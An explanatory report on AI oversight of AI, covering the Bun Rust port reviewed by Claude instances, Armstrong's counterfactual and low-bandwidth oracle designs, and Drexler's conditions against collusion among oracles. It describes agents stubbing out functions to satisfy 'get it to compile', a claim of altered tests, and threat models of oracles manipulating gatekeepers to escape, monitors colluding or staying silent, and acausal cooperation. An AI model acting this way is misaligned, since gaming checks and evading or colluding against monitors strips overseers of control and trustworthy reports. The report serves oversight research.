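# Overseeing powerful AI with separate, more capable AI questioners and oracles

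## Why use a second AI to question the first

Overseeing an AI system means judging its output and then acting on that judgement, such as by correcting the system, stopping it or approving its work. For most of the field's history, people did this themselves. They rated a chatbot's replies, read the code a model had written, or compared its answer with a known one. This works as long as a person can review the output in reasonable time and tell good from bad. When people can no longer do that, one proposed remedy is to have a second AI do part of the judging.

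An *overseer* is a person, program or other AI that judges an AI's work. A *questioner* is an overseer that asks questions of an AI, or about it, and judges the answers. A *checker* examines finished outputs or proposed actions and need not ask questions. The *subject model* is the AI under examination. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the overseer and the subject model, either of which may be more capable.

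An *agent* is an AI that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies this ability to act as the difference between agents and earlier generative models. An agent can delete a database before anyone reads about it. An *oracle* can act on the world only by answering questions, so some researchers have hoped to use oracles to judge other AIs.

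### Too long, too fast or too hard

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that human supervision does not scale easily because an agent may act faster than a person can review its actions, or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, illustrates the problem of expertise with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose moves a human overseer would struggle to evaluate.

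Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says that staff have no real choice but to have a second instance of the company's Astra model read what the first one produced.

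Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*, and Bodkin and colleagues cite two definitions of it. The 2016 definition is about using a limited amount of human oversight effectively, while the 2022 definition is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. A remedy for limited human time doesn't necessarily help when people lack the skills to supervise a system.

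### The Bun rewrite

A software project from May 2026 shows the shortage of hours with almost no shortage of skill. Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes using AI agents to move the entire tool from one programming language to another. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product.

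Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and it kept having memory bugs. Rust's compiler rejects many such bugs. Sumner estimated that porting Bun to Rust by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year. Instead, one engineer used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running about 64 instances at once at the peak, and merged the result after 11 days. At its fastest, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take a person about 25 weeks to read at 1,000 lines an hour, 40 hours a week.

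Sumner's solution was largely to use more instances of Claude. For each instance that wrote code, at least two others reviewed it. Each reviewer saw the proposed change but not the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a library that would use it a moment later, then freed the block immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed that the library would use the freed memory and then free it again.

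Sumner spent much of his effort checking whether the reviewers were catching differences between the old code and the new, and he read a lot of the code himself with the two versions side by side. At one point the agents took "get it to compile" to mean replacing the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions and left the repairs to the agents. He also had Bun's existing test suite, with about 60,000 tests and over a million assertions. The suite was written in a third language, so it could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one.

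Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, and says the team has fixed them all. One got past two reviewers per change and a million assertions. It came from a line that looks almost identical in Zig and Rust. The line always runs in Zig, but the Rust compiler removes it from the finished product, along with a step that the program needed.

The outside evidence is mixed. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the port was already in everyday use by July. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, is more sceptical. On 27 July he found that Bun had had no tagged release since 12 May, and that open change requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in eighteen days. This looks a lot like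 the original problem again, with proposals arriving faster than anyone can settle them. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch trade report, says critics complained that the developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the team skipped or deleted no tests, but both claims could be true, since a test can be kept and still check less than it used to.

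Few projects have what Bun had when it used AI to rewrite its code in Rust. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, says that repeating the rewrite would require, among other things, an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer with deep knowledge of the code.

### When checking is easier than producing

The usual reason to expect a reviewer to do better than the author, even when both are the same model, is that checking an answer tends to be easier than producing one. A sudoku that takes half an hour to solve may take only a minute to check. Complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are, has a similar distinction between P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can verify quickly. Shah and colleagues use this as an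 analogy for AI training, where people often find it easier to rate a model's answer than to write a good one.

They also describe a case where even rating is too much work. An AI drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages, and expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. A second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a possible flaw in a few lines, and a person could read those lines and quickly decide whether the flaw is real.

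The advantage disappears for some ordinary claims. Suppose a friend searches your garden for a lost earring. If she finds it, she can show it to you, but if she says it isn't there, the only way to check is to search the garden again. "This contract has no flaws" and "this software port has no bugs" are claims of the second kind. People can examine a flaw that a checker reports, but a report of no flaws is only as reliable as the search behind it.

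Without a second AI, a person would have to question the subject model directly. Experimenters have tested this in a set-up called consultancy, where a weaker judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong in half of the cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate, where two models argue for opposite answers. In the trials with human consultants, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have a reason to bring up. However, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, with little testing at scale.

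### Four ways to be superior

"More capable" can mean several things, and proposals for AI overseers tend to lean on one of them without saying which.

The simplest advantage an overseer can have is greater general ability, as when a newer or larger model watches an older or smaller one. This is comfortable where it is available, but an overseer of the strongest model in existence, the one people most want to watch, can be at best equally capable. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the supervised model's lead over its overseer grows. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to measure how quickly this happens.

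An overseer can also be superior because it has more computing time or more copies. Bun's reviewers were Claude, like the authors, but each author had two reviewers, which had no other work. A more ambitious related method, *amplification*, splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to many copies of a weaker model and combines the answers. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a bug missed by one is likely to be missed by the others. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of one of the company's safety arguments, warns of failures common to many instances that share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

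A second AI might also be good at checking work it couldn't produce itself, just as a good proofreader may be unable to write a novel. Shah and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers trained models to write critiques of code, and human raters who used the critiques caught more bugs than raters without them. If skill at checking can grow separately from general ability, a fairly modest model might usefully oversee a much stronger one. How far the two can be separated is an important empirical question.

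Last, an overseer may have more information about the subject model, such as its private reasoning, internal activations, training data, or a log of everything it did. The ideal is *informed oversight*, in which the overseer knows everything relevant that the subject model knew when it produced its output. An overseer with that much information could catch a lie even if it were slower and less clever than the subject model.

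More information does not always help, though. Sumner withheld the author's reasoning from his reviewers because he thought that whoever writes code, human or model, is biased towards getting it accepted. A reviewer who has read a persuasive justification may go easier on the code. But the justification may also reveal a problem.

### What happens to the verdict

Developers can use verdicts as a training signal, adjusting the subject model so that it gets better ones. Much of the research on scalable oversight is aimed at this use. It is the most powerful use because it changes the model itself, and probably also the most dangerous. Shah and colleagues caution that training a model against a monitor could teach it to hide bad behaviour and keep doing it.

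A verdict can also act as a gate, so that work goes ahead only after the checker approves it. Bun's reviewers raised objections to each change, and a round of fixes followed before it entered the code. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* likewise applies its check while the agent is working, without changing its training. A gate has to be quick, and every false alarm holds up good work. To limit costs, Shah and colleagues recommend running a cheap monitor on everything and sending only suspicious or unclear cases to an expensive one.

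The verdict can also come afterwards, as an audit. An auditor can take weeks and look at a sample, but the harm may already have happened. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that monitoring in general identifies problems without itself preventing them. An audit can also act as a gate on further work. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, an independent auditor picks a finished piece of AI research, and the people responsible must explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, they stop developing it further until they can.

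How much error is acceptable in an overseer depends on whether it is used to audit a model or to train it. A checker that misses one flaw in ten could be very useful for auditing but disastrous as a training signal, because training pushes the subject model towards the outputs that the checker gets wrong.

### Who checks the checker

A checker strong enough to judge a powerful AI may itself need checking, and so may any checker placed over it. Every proposal for AI oversight of AI has to stop this *regress* somewhere.

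An AI checker may be fallible or, more seriously, unwilling to do its job. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that AI agents set to watch other agents face the same risks as the agents they watch. Shah and colleagues say that a safety argument resting on AI monitors must allow for the possibility that the monitors are also misaligned and choose not to report what they see. Such cooperation between AIs, against the people relying on them to check each other, is called *collusion*. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging tools that later oversee AI, a misaligned system could also attack the oversight itself.

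Despite this, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which adds that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system. But Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The most likely way to reconcile these claims is that the laboratories use much less formal methods, closer to what Sumner did.

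In the Bun project, the regress ended with two checks that did not depend on trusting Claude, an engineer who knew the code and a test suite that predated the port. The complaint about altered tests therefore deserves more attention than the 19 regressions. The tests exist to find bugs in the port, but if the port also changed the tests, one of the two checks was no longer fully independent of Claude. Most work that people would like to give to agents also lacks a test suite like Bun's, which has a million assertions.

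To distinguish one design from another, it helps to ask what makes the overseer superior, what it can see, what effect its verdict has, why it would be honest, and how it could fail. These questions apply to small systems as well as large ones. *LLM Wardens* (2026) studies a "warden", a language model that follows a person's conversation with another model and privately warns the person about attempts at manipulation. The warden is a useful comparison to Bun's reviewers.

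| | Reviewers in the Bun port (Sumner) | Warden (*LLM Wardens*) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of superiority | Two or more reviewers per author, each with a fresh start | Knowledge that the user lacks |
| What it sees | The proposed change, without the author's reasoning | The whole conversation, without the other model's private reasoning |
| What its verdict does | Sends code back for fixes before it goes in | Advises the user, and cannot block a message |
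| Why it would be honest | An instruction to assume the code is wrong | The set-up casts it as the user's helper |
| How it could fail | Blind spots in common with the author | The user ignores a warning, or the warden misses the manipulation |

The two answers about honesty are the weakest in the table, because both rely on someone having told the model which side it is on. That may be enough for today's code review, where a reviewer has little to gain from letting a bug through, but it is a poor answer for an AI overseeing a system that people have reason to fear.

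## An oracle that may only answer questions

In the 2010s, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and several colleagues looked for a stronger reason to trust an oracle than the fact that it had been told to be on people's side. They first limited what the AI could do, and later designed its reward so that it would gain nothing by misleading people.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the same institute, suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the proposal at length in their 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*. They cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act.

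### Why the box is not enough

An AI that can build things has many ways to escape from the people in charge of it. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper, Armstrong describes a sealed box with no manipulators and ideally no moving parts under the AI's control, perhaps surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper could set off. He also argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe agent. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an agent to have different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

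People could use an oracle like this to assess another AI. Suppose an agent's plan for rerouting a country's electricity is too complicated for engineers to review. The engineers could give the oracle the plan and ask whether it would cause blackouts. They could also give it the agent's design and ask whether the agent would resist a shutdown. The oracle's advantage would be its general ability, but it would only give advice.

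But an oracle can also act on the world through its advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, once played a boxed AI against five volunteers who would each earn $10 if they kept him in. He persuaded three of them to let him out. Five role-play sessions are weak evidence, although a more capable AI might be more persuasive than a person. Armstrong adds that an oracle need not ask to be released. It could offer a brilliant invention with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares turn it off.

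LessWrong's page summarises an informal argument by Yudkowsky that any oracle is agent-like, because finding the few correct beliefs among many wrong ones is itself a goal. More computing power would help with that goal, so an oracle might have a reason to seize some. The same page describes a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, in which an oracle with goals is safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. If that is right, Armstrong's shortcut fails, because building a safe oracle would also require specifying human values, which was the hard part of building a safe agent.

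Spot checks would help a little. In the companion paper, Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then exhaustively checking perhaps a thousand of the answers. People must choose these at random after the oracle has replied, because an oracle that could recognise a test question might answer it differently. If all thousand proved correct, the overall error rate would very likely be below about 3 in 1,000. That's good for routine questions, but the checks don't rule out one disastrous lie, and they provide no evidence about questions people could never answer.

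### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate people. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would persuade someone to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle will then choose that output.

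Their first solution is the *counterfactual oracle*. People ask it to forecast some quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit, and it gives an answer *o*. With a small probability, an *erasure event*, *E*, occurs, and no one ever sees the answer. Instead, an automatic system stores it, waits until the true value of *F* is known, and gives the oracle a reward that depends on how close the forecast was. If no erasure occurs, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before anyone reads the answer.

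The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that pays best, on average, when the forecaster reports its true expectation. One example is 100 minus the square of the error.

Let ε be the probability of erasure. The oracle's expected reward is then ε times the average score in erased cases, plus (1 − ε) times zero. The oracle can affect readers only when its answer is not erased, and then its reward is zero whether they ignore the answer, obey it or release the oracle. When the answer is erased, nobody reads it, so *F* cannot depend on *o*. The average squared error in those cases is the variance of *F*, which the oracle can't change, plus the square of the gap between *o* and the expected value of *F*. The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* when nobody reads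 the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which people's reactions to a forecast change the outcome. A company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle said nothing. If people see a forecast, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 6 therefore produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Publishing a forecast of 10.5 produces a profit of exactly 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would do best by saying 10.5.

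With an erasure probability of 1 in 100 and the scoring rule above, the counterfactual oracle faces these choices:

| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Reward if erased (1 in 100) | Reward if read (99 in 100) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 79.75 | 0 | 0.80 |

The honest forecast has the higher expected reward. It still would if the erasure probability were changed to 1 in 1,000, because that would shrink both expected rewards by the same factor.

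Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies that behave this way. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if nobody read the forecast. The most profitable company, for example, would make 25 if nobody saw the forecast, but under the formula it makes 32.5 once people have read "25". The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but the network is far too simple to scheme, so the result can't show how a highly capable AI would respond to the same reward.

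The network also learned only from erased cases. At an erasure rate of 1 in 100, collecting 500 scored forecasts would take about 50,000 questions. A higher rate would speed this up, but people would lose more of their answers.

### What the unread answer is good for

Someone has to be able to score the answer when nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a question about whether a medical treatment works is only informative if people test the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, to learn from a counterfactual oracle whether an AI agent's plan would cause blackouts, engineers would have to carry out the plan in the erased cases. That might be acceptable in a simulator, but it isn't a safe way to find out whether a plan would be catastrophic.

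One way around this is to ask the oracle to forecast a human judgement. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either of his oracle designs. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, he wrote that the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were to have it report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One entrant suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum over some future period. In the electricity case, engineers could ask what a panel of experts would conclude after studying the plan for six months. The panel would have to do the study only if the oracle's answer were erased.

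This saves much expert time, but it also limits how much better the oracle's answers can be than the panel's. Even a perfect forecast of the panel's verdict repeats the panel's mistakes. If the agent has hidden a flaw that experts would miss after six months of study, the oracle scores best by answering that the plan is fine.

After an erasure, the people who asked will want to ask someone else, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If people respond to an erased answer by consulting a second oracle, the first oracle's best forecast has to include the effect of the second one's answer, so it no longer describes a world in which nobody reads an answer. In *Oracle paper*, the forum thread where Armstrong announced the work, a commenter suggested having the oracle assume that people would ignore all its future answers too. Armstrong replied that an oracle expecting *n* attempts would then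 base its answers on a world where all *n* had been erased, which has a probability of ε<sup>*n*</sup> if each erasure has probability ε. For three attempts at 1 in 100, that is one in a million, and he expected the person asking to be behaving very strangely by then. He preferred a lower erasure rate to the commenter's suggestion.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Performativity* is the tendency of a prediction to change what it predicts. The counterfactual oracle is designed to avoid exploiting this effect, but the effect remains. Its forecast of 6 would be correct if nobody read it, but is wrong once people do. Armstrong accepted this limitation in the 2019 contest, where he wrote that the answer might not mean anything real to its readers because it describes a world they don't live in.

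How much this matters depends on the question. A warning is often most useful when it describes what would happen if nobody read it. If the oracle forecasts that an agent will destroy a database, the database's owners can switch the agent off, which makes the forecast wrong but saves the database. But if they ask what will happen after they act on the warning, a counterfactual oracle has no incentive to consider that, because it is never rewarded when people have acted on its answer.

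The problem was still open in October 2026. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, name performativity among the fundamental issues with oracle predictions but offer no remedy. Their theorems are about whether an AI can give public advice that helps a defender without also helping an attacker, and they raise performativity when discussing whether anyone could build such an adviser. They describe a case where advice lets an apparent defender sabotage the attacker, so the two exchange roles and it is no longer clear which one the AI should help.

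### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, picks one answer from a fixed list that people give it. People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards, so the oracle still has a reason to influence them. Restricting it to the list takes away most of its means of doing so.

A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit of information, and an answer chosen from a list of 32 carries 5 bits, because 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. To build a longer list, the designers would estimate the length of the shortest message that could be dangerous and allow only shorter messages. Nobody knows how to make this estimate with confidence.

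Suppose the list names 32 companies and the question is which share will perform best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of answers on the list and *r*(*o*) is the chosen company's eventual rank. The best performer earns 1, the second best 30/31 and the worst 0.

This oracle has no protection against performativity. If investors buy whichever share it names, the share rises and the oracle is rewarded. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning the best answer on the list is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The worst questions are ones where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

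When success is hard to measure, people can judge the oracle's choice against a random one. In the contest post, Armstrong imagines choosing among a million AI safety projects. The oracle names one team, and people fund both that team and a randomly chosen one for a year. The oracle earns its reward if people judge that its team did better. Another contest entry applied the same method to oversight. Its author would list possible criticisms of a plan for building an aligned AI and have the oracle pick the one most worth pursuing. People would then spend time on that criticism and on a random one, and judge which had been more useful. This use is more promising than asking the oracle for a verdict, because people can examine a criticism for themselves.

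Many short answers can together carry a long message. A thousand yes/no answers carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters in a standard encoding. The paper's defence is to make the reward *episodic*, so that the oracle receives its whole reward for each answer before the next question and gains nothing extra by spreading a message over many answers. The paper also warns against splitting one answer between two oracles. Suppose 5 bits is the safe limit and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. If one oracle gives the first 5 bits and another gives the last 5, each could supply half of a dangerous message, unless people can check the first half before they request the second.

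The design is harder to make safe when the question is about another AI. It is safe only if no answer on the list can lead to the oracle's release. That seems plausible when the answers are the names of 32 companies, but much less so when they are "approve" and "reject" and the question is whether to switch on a powerful agent. A commenter on the contest described such a case, in which a hostile AI is about to appear and one of the options on the list would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle would have an incentive to recommend a different option. Even a one-bit answer can therefore be unsafe if it decides whether a system that could control the oracle's reward comes into existence.

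### Help from other oracles

The argument for the counterfactual oracle assumes that, after an erasure, nothing an oracle wrote is affecting the world, which may be false if there is more than one oracle. Suppose two laboratories each run one, and each answer has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being erased. When the first laboratory's answer is erased, people still read the second laboratory's answer 99 times out of 100. If that answer contains a plan for a hostile AI that would arrange a perfect score for the first oracle, the first oracle benefits. It can do the same for the second oracle in its own answers. The two can cooperate this way without exchanging messages if each can work out how the other reasons.

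Armstrong acknowledged that cooperation of this kind would defeat his designs. Running only one oracle doesn't solve the problem, because the oracle may not be sure it is the only one. To prevent the cooperation, he proposed an AI that first assumes every system reasoning as it does will give some harmless default answer, and then chooses its own best answer on that basis. But he warned that such an AI would tend to design successors without the restriction.

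A commenter on the 2017 paper found a version that needs no bargain. An oracle might consider sending a message that would free it and all later oracles. Earlier oracles probably reasoned the same way, so its choice to send the message is evidence that one of them has already sent one. It may then expect a freed oracle to rescue it just before shutdown. The episodic reward does not block this reasoning, because the rescue would come within the episode.

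Other commenters asked why an oracle would care only about the current episode. Armstrong answered that the designers choose its reward, so they can make the reward episodic and train the oracle in episodes. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, thought this left too much unsolved. He translated the design into machine learning terms, with an erasure selecting an episode for training after the oracle has answered. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes the same arrangement for human oversight of AI. An oracle that cannot predict the selection cannot behave well only in training, which is an advantage over using a fixed set of test questions. But training could still produce a model with some other aim that scores well, such as maximizing reward over many episodes. Dai also worried that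 an oracle might foresee a hostile agent taking over its reward signal and give answers to suit that agent. He called the 2017 paper's description of the designs as "safe and useful" wrong or misleading.

Alex Turner, another researcher, replied to Dai that the scorer is a physical machine, and that making it very hard to hack is the same task as building a perfect box. Dai thought that a system which only compares a stored number with a measured one is at least a much smaller target than a human reader. That seems right, but the 2017 proof requires more than a smaller target.

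### From answers to actions

Even an oracle that gives honest forecasts can become part of an agent. The contest entry "Superintelligent Agents" describes asking a counterfactual oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and connecting its answer to machinery that does it. The committee could recommend further questions, such as what would happen after each of several possible actions, and then recommend the action with the best forecast. Repeating this quickly enough creates a system that plans and acts at machine speed, with a real committee meeting only after erasures. The same would happen in oversight if software automatically carried out every plan an oracle approved.

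Another entry would have people write a message to their past selves after a week without an answer, and have the oracle predict that message at the start of the week. Its author noticed that if a hostile AI took power during that week, it could write the message instead, and the oracle would accurately pass it back to the present. Through a chain of such messages, the AI could send one back from years in the future. A partial remedy from the discussion is to stop using oracles after every erasure for as long as the forecast period. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI could still send a message back over one forecast period.

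### An auditor outside the oracle's control

In an early online discussion of oracles, someone asked whether people would be safer with a detailed explanation of everything the oracle told them. But the oracle would be writing the explanation. If asked to design a useful microbe, it could accurately describe how the microbe does its job but leave out the microbe's other effects. A complete record of the oracle's reasoning would be far too long for anyone to check.

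The person who raised the question proposed an independent auditor. The oracle's basic design would make it log all of its reasoning, and a separate program would read the logs, summarise them and answer people's questions at any level of detail. The oracle would have no control over this program, which might not need to be very intelligent. In this report's terms, the auditor is a questioner whose advantage is its information about the oracle.

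A sceptic replied that the oracle might choose a line of reasoning whose logs look innocent to a simple auditor. The sceptic added that an auditor clever enough to see through this might also be clever enough to cooperate with the oracle, even without contact between them. Defenders answered that the logs would also record the oracle's reasoning as it planned the deception, and that the extra work might show up in its electricity use. They also suggested telling the oracle as little as possible about how the logging works, and using several auditors, each with a different method. All of this depends on complete logs that a program can interpret, and the discussion did not settle how to build an AI that produces them.

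## Several oracles checking one another

Several auditors might keep one another honest even if none of them deserves trust alone. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Armstrong's institute, Drexler (2019) argued that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of very capable oracles without trusting any one of them. Drexler recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement of the argument, that in about 1990 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, urged him to publish the idea.

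In the earlier example of rerouting a country's electricity, several oracles propose plans, several others look for flaws, and people choose a plan after reading the criticisms. A flawed plan gets through only if every critic either misses the flaw or keeps quiet about it. If they all miss it, they have made correlated errors, but if they notice it and keep quiet for purposes of their own, they are colluding, which is what Drexler's argument is about.

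### What makes collusion difficult

Drexler listed five conditions that tend to disrupt collusion, and his later version adds a sixth.

Two of them concern how many oracles must collude. There should be many oracles, and the deception should fail unless all of them take part. A single oracle that points out the flaw can then defeat the deception, provided that people can confirm the flaw once they see it.

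The oracles should also differ in their training histories and objectives. For example, a proposer might earn reward when its plan survives criticism, and a critic when it exposes a fault, so that the critic misses out on reward if it stays silent about a fault.

Another condition is that each oracle makes a single decision and sees little of what the others do. Members of a price-fixing cartel can watch one another's prices and punish anyone who cheats, but an oracle that answers each question from the same fixed model, with no memory of earlier questions, can't keep track of which others kept a bargain. Drexler would also give each oracle only the information its task requires, so it may not be told which other systems are checking the plan or what information they have. He later added the condition that messages should travel only through a few channels chosen by the designers.

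He argues that developers have ordinary reasons to do all this. Competing proposals produce better answers, varied critics find more mistakes, and a fixed model gives more stable results. If he is right, developers would not have to accept a clumsy design to make the system safe.

Drexler assumes that developers can build oracles this capable and control what information reaches them. In 2019 he wrote that such conditions would "preclude" deceptive collusion, which he softened slightly to "effectively preclude" in the restatement.

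The 2025 version places the oracles in a larger organisation. Generative models compete to propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from competing AI systems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. The critics' verdicts are therefore advice to a human decision-maker, much as in Armstrong's single-oracle design.

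### Cooperation without a message

When Drexler put his case to other AI safety researchers, critics replied that very capable systems would notice that they could all do better by cooperating. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* discusses the opposing hope that AIs with different goals have no loyalty to each other, and that people, who move first, can set things up so that AIs benefit from betraying one another.

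Different goals may not be enough to stop oracles from colluding. Suppose two oracles each want control of the world's resources, and each values having it at 1 and not having it at 0. If they expose each other, people stay in charge and both get 0. If both keep quiet, they take over and toss a coin for control, so each expects 0.5. Both therefore prefer to keep quiet, even though their goals conflict.

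This changes if the oracles' goals are exactly opposed. Suppose each oracle values its rival's victory at −1. The coin toss is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, which is no better than leaving people in charge. Critics doubted that anyone could train models precisely enough to produce such goals. Developers could instead offer each oracle a reward, worth more than 0.5 to it, for exposing the other. That works only if the oracle values the reward and expects people to deliver it.

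Two oracles that are copies will give the same answer to the same question without discussing it. Drexler accepts this and says that for some purposes people must treat many copies as one source of information. Oracles that aren't copies would have to predict each other's reasoning to give matching answers, which is harder, but critics expected very capable systems to manage it.

Drexler replies that a system clever enough to infer that others like it exist would also infer that there are systems unlike it, some assigned to catch it, and would see that colluding is risky. Suppose a plot needs 20 oracles to stay silent, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, so the plot fails about 64% of the time.

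But critics argue that the oracles' decisions may not be independent. If all 20 follow the same reasoning about when to cooperate, they will probably all speak up or all keep quiet, and the chance of exposure could be close to 5%. Adding more oracles of the same kind would hardly raise that chance. One participant in the debate thought collusion between two very capable systems with no other constraints would be almost certain, but that a large and carefully designed group could make it very unlikely.

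Drexler also objected to the burden of proof, since a single workable arrangement would refute the claim he was answering, that highly capable AIs will always collude. A critic replied that this standard is of little use to someone deciding what to build, who needs to know how likely collusion is in the system at hand. The critic considered collusion between copies reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. Models connected to the internet would also be hard to isolate, and models trained on much of the same text would share a lot of knowledge.

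Some of the remedies Drexler suggested work even on copies. Developers could deny the oracles a common clock so they can't coordinate the timing of their actions. They could also save an oracle's state and rerun it from that point with altered questions. The oracle would not remember the earlier attempts, so an auditor could try many variations and look for contradictory answers.

A more basic objection is that this kind of oversight requires AIs to think about deception and other minds. One opponent would rather build a single system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it begins to think about minds at all. That restriction would prevent the AI critics in Drexler's proposal from doing their work.

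### An oracle that refuses every deal

To prevent such cooperation, Armstrong proposed using the AI described earlier, which assumes that every system that reasons as it does gives a harmless default answer. He wanted it to refuse all deals with other oracles, even those that would benefit every oracle involved.

Armstrong explained that an oracle can still cooperate with another even if it takes the other oracles' answers as given and considers only what its own answer will cause. Suppose a second oracle can commit to a policy such as helping the first if the first helps it. The first oracle can't commit to refusing, so it accepts if it predicts the offer and would gain from it.

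The remedy asks an oracle to imagine that a piece of reasoning had produced a different result. A contributor to the forum discussion *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a similar exercise, in which someone runs a realistic simulation of the world, pauses it whenever anything computes the millionth digit of pi, changes the result to 7 and lets the simulation continue. The maths books inside it would all give the digit as 7. The contributor finds the idea meaningful but concedes that what counts as a computation may be hard to define formally. An oracle would have much the same trouble deciding which other systems reason as it does.

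### Honest checkers with the same blind spot

Oracles that refuse every deal could still make the same mistakes. Suppose three oracles each miss 10% of the faults in a set of plans. If their mistakes are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose the checkers have a common blind spot that covers 5% of the faults, perhaps because none of them learned about a certain kind of transformer failure. All three miss every fault in the blind spot. To miss 10% overall, each must also miss about 5.3% of the remaining faults. If those other mistakes are independent, all three miss

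0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5% of the faults. This is 50 times as many as before, although each checker is exactly as accurate as it was.

| Three checkers that each miss 10% of faults | Missed by all three, out of 10,000 faults |
|---|---|
| All mistakes independent | 10 |
| Two have a common blind spot, the third errs independently | About 53 |
| All three have the same blind spot | About 501 |
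| Identical copies that make the same mistakes | 1,000 |

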